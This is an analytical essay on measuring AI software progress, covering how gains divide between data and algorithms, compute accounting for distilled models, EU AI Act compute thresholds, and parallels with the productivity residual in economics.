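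| Anthropic | 3 times per year | Informal estimate with no reasoning given |

The figures from Davidson and colleagues are for individual techniques, so they don't give a yearly rate. Some of the techniques, such as better prompting, involve no training. Multiplying the gains to get a total would also be risky, because the techniques may overlap.

The tenfold gain from reasoning models was a single jump, measured on tests such as GPQA and MATH. It combined a new kind of RL, large sets of problems that a program could grade, and more compute spent on each answer. The gain may be smaller on tasks unlike those in RL training. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. One explanation it offers is that recent RL training hasn't focused on such conditions.

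Anthropic's figure matches the 3× per year that Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining in 2024, but Anthropic gives no method, so the match doesn't confirm either number. None of the three figures separates data improvements from algorithmic improvements.

### What experiments on algorithms can explain

Ho's best guess, that training efficiency improves 10× per year, would mean that training became about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. But the two models' algorithms are fairly similar, and Ho doubts that their differences can explain a gain that large. He suggests two explanations: better data, and a few algorithmic changes whose benefits grow with compute.

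Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to use experiments on individual changes to account for an earlier observational estimate that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They first altered one part of a small Transformer at a time, such as its optimizer or the way it represents word order. Most changes had a compute multiplier below 2. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the changes had a multiplier of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

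They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at an easy performance target to 29 times at a harder one. They extended the two curves to the compute of a large 2023 model to get the figures below.

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of explained gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
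| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 | 100% |

The second row is the move from the 2020 "Kaplan" rule, which put most extra compute into larger models, to the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, which increases model size and the amount of text equally. This move changes how much text a model sees but not which text, so the row doesn't measure data quality. The benefits of this move and of the switch to the Transformer both grow with compute, and together the two changes account for 88% of the explained gain.

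The figure of 352 is an extrapolation from tiny models across several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with compute, and that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The conclusion that a few changes dominate is more reliable than the exact number, because the two large changes still accounted for most of the explained gain when the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25%.

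If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same type of modern Transformer each year with more compute. Efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not grow when measured against a plainer Transformer, because the advantage over that model stays at a factor of 2. An observational study could therefore find rapid progress in a period when neither the data nor the algorithms improved.

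The same thing could happen in post-training. In the RL experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the larger batch did worse at first and better later, so a team that moved to it and kept adding compute would see its multiplier rise. In an estimate based on release dates, each year's rise would count as the effect of new software.

### Does this leave only a small role for data?

Dividing 22,000 by 3,360 leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the remainder could come from data selection, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), smaller innovations they didn't test, and errors in their extrapolation. Because of those possible errors, the factor may not be an upper limit on what better data contributed.

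They ran no experiments on datasets. Their only figure for data is an estimate of at most a factor of 3, based on an earlier comparison in which most older web datasets were within that factor of each other in efficiency. They considered this estimate too uncertain to include in the total. The same comparison claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. The seven-by-seven pretraining experiment later put the gain from better text between 2019 and 2025 at a factor of 12.

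An earlier version of the paper explained more of the total, leaving a factor of only about 3, which prompted an online argument. One reader inferred that data had contributed at most a factor of 3 in 11 years, but also pointed out that both the total and the explained part measure loss, the error in predicting text. Better data may improve scores on mathematics or coding tests much more than it improves loss, and a total based on loss would miss most of that improvement. A coauthor replied that the team was not claiming that data filled the gap, or making any claim about what drives capabilities more broadly.

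The objection seems right, and it applies even more strongly to post-training. Fine-tuning on worked mathematics solutions can make a model much better at mathematics without making it better at predicting web pages. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out RL. It gives good reason to doubt that many small algorithmic inventions produced the historical trend, but it can't show how much of a recent post-training gain came from data.

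### Similar algorithms, better scores

The case for data therefore rests mostly on indirect evidence. Ho credits the best version of it to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Part of the argument is a comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) with Meta's Llama 2 (2023). The two have nearly the same architecture and a similar training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2's training text was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering.

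A new architecture is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. But Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on about 2 trillion, so a Qwen3 model used about 18 times as much pretraining compute as a Llama 2 model of the same size. Their post-training algorithms also differed, because Qwen3 went through RL for reasoning and Llama 2 did not. Synthetic text further complicates the estimates, which usually leave out the compute of the model that generated it.

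The comparison also depends on what the benchmarks test, because developers can aim their training data at the kinds of tasks in popular benchmarks. Llama 2 might, for example, be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, which no popular benchmark measures. Epoch AI says this targeting makes it only slightly more doubtful that progress is fast, because models generalize to some extent beyond the tests.

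In the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, giving older and newer models the same task training removed most of the newer models' apparent advantage. Task training is a form of data, so this result supports the view that data produced much of the measured gain. It also suggests that the gain was narrower than it appeared from the benchmark scores.

### Spending on data and environments

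Developers pay a great deal for training material. Kourabi and Patel put the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, at more than $1.4 billion, and its competitor Surge's at close to $1 billion a year. In *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026), Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year. Several of the 18 people they interviewed from environment startups and AI developers put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000.

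Spending this much probably means companies think the material is useful, but it doesn't measure how much the model improves. A dataset can be expensive because doctors and lawyers charge a lot for their time, while a change to the loss function may cost almost nothing to copy. Exclusive contracts also cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so some of the money buys an advantage over competitors rather than better tasks. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many cloned websites sold as environments are too buggy to be useful.

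Larger compute budgets may also lead to larger data budgets. A company that plans to do more RL needs more tasks, because a model learns nothing from a task once it always succeeds at it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that RL training uses about $2,400 of compute per task. If tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, a billion dollars would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them. Training on all of them would take $1.2 billion to $12 billion of compute, so any improvement that followed the purchase would reflect both the data and the compute.

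Compute remains a larger expense than data. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute for 2026 was about $19 billion, roughly double the 2025 figure. But a small expense can remove a bottleneck, and Barber and Denain describe the supply of good tasks as a key one. Researchers therefore can't use budgets to divide a gain between data and algorithms.

Labs also make some purchases to improve performance on a particular kind of test or product. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of cloned websites, typically for about $20,000 each, to develop an agent that uses a browser. Training on these sites should help the agent on similar websites, but a high score there would be weak evidence of its general ability.

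### Successive products from one base model

According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. They conclude that all the improvement in OpenAI's models over 18 months came from post-training and greater RL compute. If they are right about the base model, better pretraining can't explain the gains, so this is stronger evidence for the importance of post-training than the comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2.

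However, using the same base model doesn't hold the post-training algorithm or the RL budget fixed. OpenAI may have improved its training method between releases, and the later models also had more RL compute and could reason for longer before answering. Kourabi and Patel attribute the gains to both the large volume of data that OpenAI bought and the scaling of RL. To isolate the effect of the data, OpenAI would have to retrain the GPT-4o base on the newer environments with o1's algorithm and compute budget.

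They also believe that purchased environments played a huge part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. This is plausible, but they don't compare the models with versions trained without those environments.

Ho makes a related argument about the whole industry. Capabilities kept improving in the year before he wrote, although training compute did not grow much. He thinks better data explains this more easily than algorithms whose benefits grow with compute. But if the compute estimates miss much of the RL that Kourabi and Patel describe, total training compute may have grown more than it appeared.

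### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much better information than outsiders usually get. Staff at METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

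METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times with other companies' models included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

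These headline figures split the acceleration by whether AI assistance or something else caused it, not by whether the data or the algorithms improved. Either cause can improve both. For example, an AI system could improve the data by writing more reliable graders or improve the algorithm by finding a better way to estimate advantages, and both kinds of work would count toward the 80%.

Later analyses of the result don't make the distinction either. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as training compute times compute multipliers, which she attributes to work on algorithms and architectures. If compute grows at its old rate and overall progress doubles, the multipliers must grow more than twice as fast. The factor is 3 if they previously supplied half of the progress (in logarithms) and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds. Cotra estimates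 2.5 to 3. Her model has no separate term for data, so any gain from better environments is counted in the multipliers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, divides the acceleration between research labor and research compute, and argues that AI's share falls below half once the growth in research compute is taken into account. But developers use both labor and compute to build datasets and to test algorithms, so this division does not separate data improvements from algorithmic ones.

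Anthropic may have the figures needed to separate data improvements from algorithmic ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes metrics on pretraining and RL and the training compute for each. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

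## Whose compute counts when one model makes another's data?

Estimates of software progress depend on what counts as a model's training compute. A student model can learn a skill from a stronger teacher in a short training run, even though the teacher needed a very long one. If a database records only the student's run, the student's training software appears far more efficient than it is.

DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, is an early example. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute, which is a thirty- to fortyfold saving. Anyone who already has BERT can get this saving, but a developer without it would have to train BERT first, and the two runs together would take about 103% of BERT's compute.

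Even if BERT is already available, a compute multiplier of thirty is probably too high. BERT's original recipe would have reached 97% of its final performance before the end of training, so the fair comparison is with the compute used up to that point.

### A worked estimate for OpenThinker3-7B

OpenThinker3-7B owes its large gains in mathematics and coding to 1.2 million examples written by QwQ-32B. The compute behind it has three main parts:

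$$C=6N_sTE+2N_tT+\frac{C_t}{K}$$

The first term is the compute used to train the student, where $N_s$ is the student's number of parameters, $T$ is the number of tokens in the dataset and $E$ is the number of passes over it. The second is the compute used to generate the traces with a teacher of $N_t$ parameters. The third is one use's share of the teacher's training compute, $C_t$, which is split equally among $K$ uses.

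Guha and colleagues made five passes over the data, and the traces in their sample of 12,000 examples averaged 11,593 tokens. If the whole dataset is similar, it contains about 13.9 billion tokens, which gives

$$\text{student's training}=6\times(7\times10^9)\times(13.9\times10^9)\times5\approx2.9\times10^{21}\text{ FLOP}$$

$$\text{generation}=2\times(32\times10^9)\times(13.9\times10^9)\approx0.9\times10^{21}\text{ FLOP}$$

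They give no figure for the compute used to train QwQ-32B, so the third term has to be estimated. Alibaba built the model on its Qwen2.5 series, which it reported pretraining on about 18 trillion tokens. Assuming all 32 billion parameters were trained on that many tokens, pretraining took roughly $3.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP, more than a thousand times the compute used to fine-tune the student. This estimate excludes the RL that turned the base model into a reasoning model.

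Suppose the old recipe, training without a teacher, would take ten times the student's training compute, or $29\times10^{21}$ FLOP, to reach the same scores.

| Compute counted | Total (10²¹ FLOP) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 2.9 | 10 |
| Student's training and generation | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| Both, plus 1/10,000 of the teacher's training | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Both, plus 1/1,000 of the teacher's training | 7.3 | 4.0 |
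| Both, plus 1/100 of the teacher's training | 38 | 0.8 |
| Both, plus all of the teacher's training | 3,460 | 0.008 |

The same model can look ten times more efficient than the old recipe or a hundred times less efficient, depending on how much of the teacher's compute is counted. It breaks even when that compute is spread over about 136 uses of the teacher.

The effect of adding generation doesn't depend on the trace length, because $T$ cancels when one term is divided by the other. What matters is the relative size of the two models and the number of passes:

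$$\frac{2N_tT}{6N_sTE}=\frac{N_t}{3N_sE}=\frac{32}{3\times7\times5}\approx0.30$$

With one pass instead of five, generating the traces would have taken about one and a half times as much compute as training on them.

The teacher's share depends almost entirely on $K$, which nobody knows. Anyone can download QwQ-32B, so Alibaba can't tell how many teams have trained on its answers. Equal shares would also assign as much of the teacher's compute to a team that used a thousand traces as to one that used a million. Dividing by tokens would be fairer, but would require estimating how many tokens the model has ever generated, including in ordinary chat.

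FLOP counts also understate how much hardware capacity generation used. Guha and colleagues used 22,000 hours on H100 chips to write the traces and 25,000 hours on A100 chips to train the student. An H100 can do about three times as many operations per second as an A100, so writing the traces used nearly three times as much hardware capacity as the training, though only 30% as many FLOP. Generation leaves much of the chip idle because the model writes one token at a time, whereas training processes all the tokens of a trace together. If the table measured hardware capacity and the old recipe still used ten times as much as the student's training, adding generation would reduce the multiplier from 10 to less than 3.

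Making the data also took compute at an earlier step, when a GPT model answered about 3 million candidate mathematics questions to filter them. The final dataset has 850,000 mathematics examples, which at 16 answers per question required only about 53,000 of those candidates. OpenAI hasn't published the GPT model's size, so its share of the compute can't be worked out.

These figures cover only post-training. Pretraining the student's own base model took about $760\times10^{21}$ FLOP, again assuming 18 trillion tokens. If both recipes start from that base and both totals include its pretraining, the multiplier falls from 10 to about 1.03. Whether to count generation then hardly matters, but the multiplier also barely reflects a tenfold gain in post-training.

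### When both recipes use a teacher

Counting the teacher can also make a new method look better. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a way of training in which the student writes the answers and the teacher grades every token. The advantage of a token is

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

so the student becomes less likely to write a token that it finds more probable than the teacher does. The teacher only has to read the student's answer, which takes a single forward pass (one run through the network without an update).

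The lab began with Qwen3-8B-Base, fine-tuned on 400,000 prompts from the OpenThoughts3 dataset. This model scored 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. From the fine-tuning trend, the lab estimated that ordinary distillation would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%.

| Method | Student FLOP | Teacher FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 2 million prompts (extrapolated) | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
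| On-policy distillation | 0.082 × 10²¹ | 0.084 × 10²¹ |

If the SFT traces already exist, the team needs compute only for the student's training under the old method but for both models under the new one, which gives a 9-fold saving. If the team has to generate the traces, the saving is about 30-fold. Leaving out the teacher's compute under both methods gives an 18-fold saving. Thinking Machines Lab also estimates an 18-fold saving in GPU-hours when the traces already exist, because the teacher can score many tokens in parallel.

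Here, including the compute for generation raises the multiplier, because the old recipe uses the teacher more heavily than the new one. All three figures depend on the extrapolated SFT run. They also assume the compute of a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the lab used an 8-billion-parameter one, which performed slightly better.

The Qwen team's own results, which the lab quotes, look even more favorable to distillation. From a starting score of 55.0% on AIME 2024, RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. But those 1,800 hours don't include the teacher's training. If the teacher had also needed 17,920 hours of RL, distilling it into one student would bring the total to 19,720 hours, more than giving the student RL directly. With two students, the total would average 10,760 hours per student. If the teacher's RL had taken five times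 as many hours, the team would need at least six students for distillation to use less compute than running RL on each student.

On-policy distillation is also hard to classify as a data or an algorithmic improvement. According to the lab, it can be implemented by changing one line of an RL program that penalizes drift from a reference model, so that the teacher becomes the reference. If graders count as data, much of the gain over RL comes from data, because the teacher is a more informative grader and the update rule stays nearly the same.

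### Four accounting conventions

No single total is correct for every purpose. The four conventions below each add something to the one before.

| What to count | Question it answers | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | What does another student cost once the data exist? | Spend more on the teacher's traces so that the student needs less training |
| Plus generation | What do a new dataset and student cost if a teacher is available? | Buy traces from a seller that doesn't disclose its compute |
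| Plus a share of the teacher's training | What did the capability cost, spread over everyone who used the teacher? | Assume a very large number of uses |
| Plus failed runs, data ablations and labor, valued in money | What did it cost to discover the recipe? | Charge experiments and staff to other projects |

Finding the recipe for OpenThinker3-7B probably took much more compute than applying it. The project ran roughly a thousand experiments with about 31,600 examples each, for a total of about 26 times as many examples as the final dataset. If the traces had the same average length as those in the final dataset, the experiments would also have taken about 26 times as much training compute as the final run.

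The answers for each of these experimental datasets cost about $300. A thousand new datasets would therefore cost $300,000, although many experiments could reuse existing answers. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, writing the final traces and training the final model would cost about $94,000. Labor could exceed both, at $500,000 if each of the paper's 50 authors had spent one month on the project at $10,000 a month.

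Valuing everything in money instead of counting FLOP means the buyer may not have to guess $K$, because the price of a commercial model's answer may already include part of the cost of training the model. But the price can also reflect a profit or a subsidy, and competition may lower it without any change in the compute used.

A fair comparison must use the same convention for both recipes. The old recipe had failed experiments too, so counting them only for the new recipe would make it look worse than it is. A team that copies a published recipe doesn't have to repeat most of these experiments, so the second convention is usually the right one for that team.

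Reporting each compute item on its own line would be the most useful practice for separating data from algorithms, because readers could then calculate the total that suits their question. If two algorithms train on the same traces, counting the compute used to generate those traces adds the same amount to both totals. This leaves the difference between the totals unchanged but pulls their ratio toward 1, so even with identical data, the multiplier can depend on whether generation is counted.

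### Capabilities that no teacher has

Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. But as Epoch AI points out, if the largest model anyone has trained used $10^{25}$ FLOP, distillation doesn't show how to get beyond its abilities with another $10^{25}$ FLOP. The usual idea of effective compute doesn't apply here, because a thirtyfold compute saving on a student doesn't mean that the same developer could train a frontier model as if it had thirty times more compute.

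The saving matters most to developers who are behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists using stronger laboratories' models, for example to generate synthetic data, as one of three main ways a laboratory with little compute can become more efficient. Distilled models belong in an estimate of how fast followers catch up, because followers will normally use whatever models are available, but they can be misleading in an estimate of progress at the frontier.

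Some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress, which suggests that the uncounted compute of teacher models doesn't explain all of it. The exclusions are imperfect, though, because developers don't always disclose how they made their data.

A student can still outperform its teacher on a particular task. Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. They collected five answers for each of 2,000 opinions, kept the answers that agreed with the majority, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them. The student's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 81.9%, while R1 scored 73.9%. Filtering with experts' labels instead of the majority vote gave 82.8%.

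The majority vote removed many of R1's occasional mistakes, so it added information that a single R1 answer lacks. This worked because R1 was usually right already. If a teacher nearly always fails at a task, its majority answer will usually be wrong too, and progress has to come from another source, such as RL with a reliable grader.

A student can also combine the skills of several teachers, ending up with a range that no single teacher had. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialized teachers, each with its own training pipeline. If NVIDIA built those teachers mainly for this purpose, most of their training compute should be counted toward the one student rather than divided among hundreds of hypothetical uses.

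This kind of training is now common. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have used on-policy distillation. Distillation may also affect estimates for the most capable models. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5, a larger model. If so, o3's own training compute would leave out a large part of the compute used to produce it.

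### What databases and regulators count

Epoch AI keeps a public database of more than 3,700 AI models. *Estimation*, which explains its methods, counts the pretraining of any base model that a developer builds on. *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, lists a field for fine-tuning compute but none for a teacher's compute. A model's compute figure therefore includes the compute used to train the weights it starts from, but not the compute of a teacher whose answers it learns from. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* names distillation, synthetic data and reward models as uses of compute that existing measures miss.

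The total can determine a developer's obligations under European law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for calculating this figure, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

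The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data are not public, and so does the compute for samples the developer throws away. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The compute used to produce any weights the developer merges or starts from also counts.

Developers may leave out:

- the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data;
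- the training of teacher models used in distillation;
- the training of reward models and value models;
- model evaluations, and experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them.

This is close to the second convention, with an exception for public data. The exception is practical, because public synthetic text can be impossible to tell apart from other public text. But it also means that publishing a dataset can lower a model's official compute. The traces behind OpenThinker3-7B are public, so the compute used to generate them need not count. If the team had kept them private, it would have added $0.9\times10^{21}$ FLOP. Either way, the model is far below the threshold, at about $0.08\times10^{25}$ FLOP including its base model.

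The rules also count compute differently for different RL algorithms. Developers may leave out the compute used to train PPO's value model, but they presumably must count the extra rollouts that GRPO often needs, because the model learns from them. Two runs with equal total compute could therefore have different official totals.

The larger gap is that a teacher's training compute does not count toward its student's total. A company could train a teacher with $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP and use it to produce a student whose own training and data generation took $0.9\times10^{25}$. The student would fall below the threshold despite learning from a model well above it. However, the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

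*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting data curation and the teachers used in distillation. It says an earlier draft from the Commission supported this, but the July guidelines leave out the teachers' training. The paper would also exclude open resources, as would the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The training of QwQ-32B would then presumably not count toward OpenThinker3-7B, because Alibaba released the weights, but the training of an identical private teacher would.

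## Should better data count as algorithmic progress?

A developer may carefully measure a saving from better data and decide whose compute to count, but still not know whether to call it algorithmic progress. When Beren Millidge argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, one reader agreed but replied that it still counts. That reader saw the dispute as mostly about wording. But people also use estimates of algorithmic progress for other purposes, such as predicting how fast AI would improve if AI systems did the research, and then it matters whether the estimates include gains from data.

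### Four ways to count

Anson Ho of Epoch AI counts data and algorithmic improvements together as "software progress", which he measures by the training compute saved. Cleaner data and a better optimizer both count because both save compute, and he considers "algorithmic progress" a misnomer for the total. The best argument for this convention is that comparisons of released models show only the combined effect, so the evidence doesn't justify a name that credits algorithms alone.

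When gains are reported as a single total, people tend to assume they have a single cause. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which measures how much AI models speed up office work, calls every gain that growth in training compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". The paper says this remainder includes users' learning, which has nothing to do with how the model was trained.

Millidge wants forecasters to treat compute, algorithms and data as three separate factors. He points out that developers don't release a model the size of GPT-4 trained on GPT-3's data, and probably never train one. Outsiders therefore can't see how much worse such a model would be, and they credit the gain from data to scale or to clever ideas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists compute, algorithmic advances and data as separate drivers of progress. However, it describes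 algorithmic advances as improvements in how efficiently compute turns into performance, and better data also improve that efficiency. Separating the three factors is therefore useful only if algorithms are defined by more than the compute they save.

Separating data gains from algorithmic gains also requires experiments. Millidge suggested training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on data from each of those years. The seven-by-seven pretraining experiment later did something close to this and found a larger gain from data than from the recipe, as he had expected. There is still no equivalent experiment for post-training.

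Some people count synthetic data as a product of the algorithm. In an online discussion, one commenter cited AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its training games were data, but the algorithm generated them, and the games got better as its play improved. This argument works well for self-play, where the training data changes with the model.

The case for counting algorithm-generated data as algorithmic progress is weaker for a fixed set of reasoning traces. The traces behind OpenThinker3-7B came from a stronger model, and another team could use them to train a different student with the same SFT loss. If using an algorithm to make data were enough to reclassify it, web pages selected by a trained classifier would be algorithmic progress too, and hardly any progress would still count as data progress. Go also has a perfect grader because its rules determine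 who won, whereas for most post-training tasks someone has to build the grader.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), divides progress into five groups: changes to the core learning algorithm, techniques for handling longer inputs, tuning for particular hardware, better data, and changes that he thinks can't really be measured as efficiency. He puts RLHF, RL with checkable answers, and long reasoning in the last group.

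The same commenter objected that these changes can have a compute multiplier, because a small model with RL can match a larger base model without it. Both positions are right for some scores. A multiplier makes sense when the old recipe could reach the score with enough compute; otherwise, it is better to report a new capability than an enormous compute saving. Comparing two RL recipes is also easier than comparing RL with no RL, since both recipes may reach the same score.

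Suppose a new recipe needs a twelfth of the old recipe's compute. New expert-written problems cut compute by a factor of 3, synthetic solutions by a factor of 2, and a new RL stage by a factor of 2. In this simplified example, the factors multiply.

| Convention | Algorithms | Data | Reported separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| One total | 12× for both together | Included in the 12× | Nothing |
| Three terms | 2× | 6× | Compute |
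| Synthetic data as an algorithm's product | 4× | 3× | Nothing |
| Byrnes's groups | 1× | 6× | The RL stage |

People who agree on what happened can therefore report algorithmic progress as anything from no saving to a twelvefold one, depending on the convention they use. A forecast that takes its starting figure from one convention and its expected growth from another will be wrong.

Byrnes applies his groups to nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning to the hardware, and 8 from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, and better data accounts for about 45% of it on a logarithmic scale. These factors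 are rough guesses made to fit the total, but the 8 for data is not far from the factor of 12 found between broadly similar text collections in the pretraining experiment.

### The residual in economics

Economists have argued about a similar quantity since the 1950s. An economy's output can grow faster than its labor and capital, and in 1957 Robert Solow derived a way to calculate the difference. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, a history of the idea, gives it as

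$$\text{residual}=\frac{\dot Q}{Q}-s_K\frac{\dot K}{K}-s_L\frac{\dot L}{L}$$

where $Q$ is output, $K$ capital and $L$ labor. Each fraction is a growth rate, and $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of income that go to capital and labor. If output grows by 4%, capital by 3% and labor by 1%, and capital receives a third of income, the inputs explain about 1.7 points and the residual is about 2.3.

Many economists interpreted the residual as technical progress. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance" because it also contains measurement errors and any inputs that economists left out.

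In *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) tried to eliminate the productivity residual, the output growth not explained by growth in inputs, by measuring the inputs properly. Counting workers, for example, treats everyone's labor as equal, so they weighted men's hours by the pay at each level of schooling. In their figures for 1963, an hour from a man with four years of college counted nearly four times as much as an hour from one with at most four years of elementary school. A better-educated workforce then counts as more labor, even if total hours stay the same.

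They applied this and other corrections to the US private economy for 1945 to 1965:

| Corrections so far | Productivity growth per year | Share of output growth explained by inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60% | 52.4% |
| How inputs and outputs are added up | 1.49% | 54.3% |
| Prices of investment goods | 1.41% | 61.0% |
| How intensively people and machines work | 0.96% | 71.6% |
| Differences between types of capital | 0.58% | 82.7% |
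| Differences in workers' schooling | 0.10% | 96.7% |

The residual shrank to almost nothing, but other economists disputed the result. According to Hulten, Edward Denison found that this result differed from his own partly because of an adjustment that used electricity consumption to estimate how heavily firms used their machines. Without that adjustment, and over the same years as his study, the residual was far from zero. Griliches (1988), in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity*, reviewed the criticism and still supported the main argument. Official figures have continued to show a sizable residual. For 1948 to 1996, Hulten's table attributes 1.2 of the 3.4 percentage points of yearly growth in US private business output to productivity.

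### Is better data like a better-educated workforce?

Millidge's proposal resembles the schooling correction. Estimates of AI progress count additional text as compute but leave the benefit of better text in the residual, much as a simple count of workers leaves out their schooling. If software progress is 10× per year and better data accounts for a factor of 5, correcting for data quality leaves a factor of 2 for everything else.

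The dispute over how intensively machines are used has a counterpart in AI. Byrnes imagines a developer that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. The developer may call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while outsiders who assume a constant utilization rate have already counted it as growth in compute. Multiplying the algorithmic gain by the compute growth counts the same improvement twice.

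Developers pay for both data and algorithms, so cost is not a reason to treat only data as an input. In economics, Jorgenson and Griliches use cost as the test of an input, and reserve the residual for improvements that cost nothing. By that test, if a hundred salaried researchers spend a year finding a better loss function, their work is as much an input as a purchased dataset. The residual would include only improvements a developer got free, for example by reading a competitor's paper.

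The schooling correction also used wages to measure how much an extra hour of work adds to output. Training data have no comparable price, because a task's cost is a poor guide to how much a model learns from it. The factor of 5 for data in the example would therefore have to come from training experiments, not financial accounts.

Any number of firms can also use the same data at once, as Jones and Tonetti (2020) point out in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, whereas an hour of labor spent in one factory is not available to another. Solow's method weights each input by its share of income. If a dataset costs a million dollars to make and almost nothing to copy, its weight could be large for the first user and close to zero for the second, even if both gain equally from it.

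Finally, education is useful in many jobs, while a dataset may help with only one kind of task. A dataset's value also depends on the model. A model learns nothing from an RL task it always solves, so the same environments can lose their value as models improve. A single index of data quality, comparable to years of schooling, would be hard to construct, so it makes more sense to state a dataset's value for a particular base model, algorithm and set of tests.

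### Extending the trend

For a short forecast, one total is usually enough. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates progress from the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. With $Y$ for this time horizon, $C$ for training compute and $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, it calculates

$$\frac{d\log A}{dt}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\frac{d\log Y}{dt}-\frac{d\log C}{dt}$$

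where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when compute grows by 1%. The first term on the right is the growth in effective compute needed to explain the longer horizons, and subtracting the growth in actual compute leaves the residual. The result is about 3.5× per year, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×. It includes post-training and makes no attempt to separate data from algorithms. Someone who expects the same mix of improvements to continue doesn't need the split.

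Separating data from algorithms matters if one of them might stop improving. Suppose software progress is 10× per year, with a factor of 5 from data and 2 from algorithms. Over three years the total would be 1,000×, but if data stopped improving at the start, it would be only 8×.

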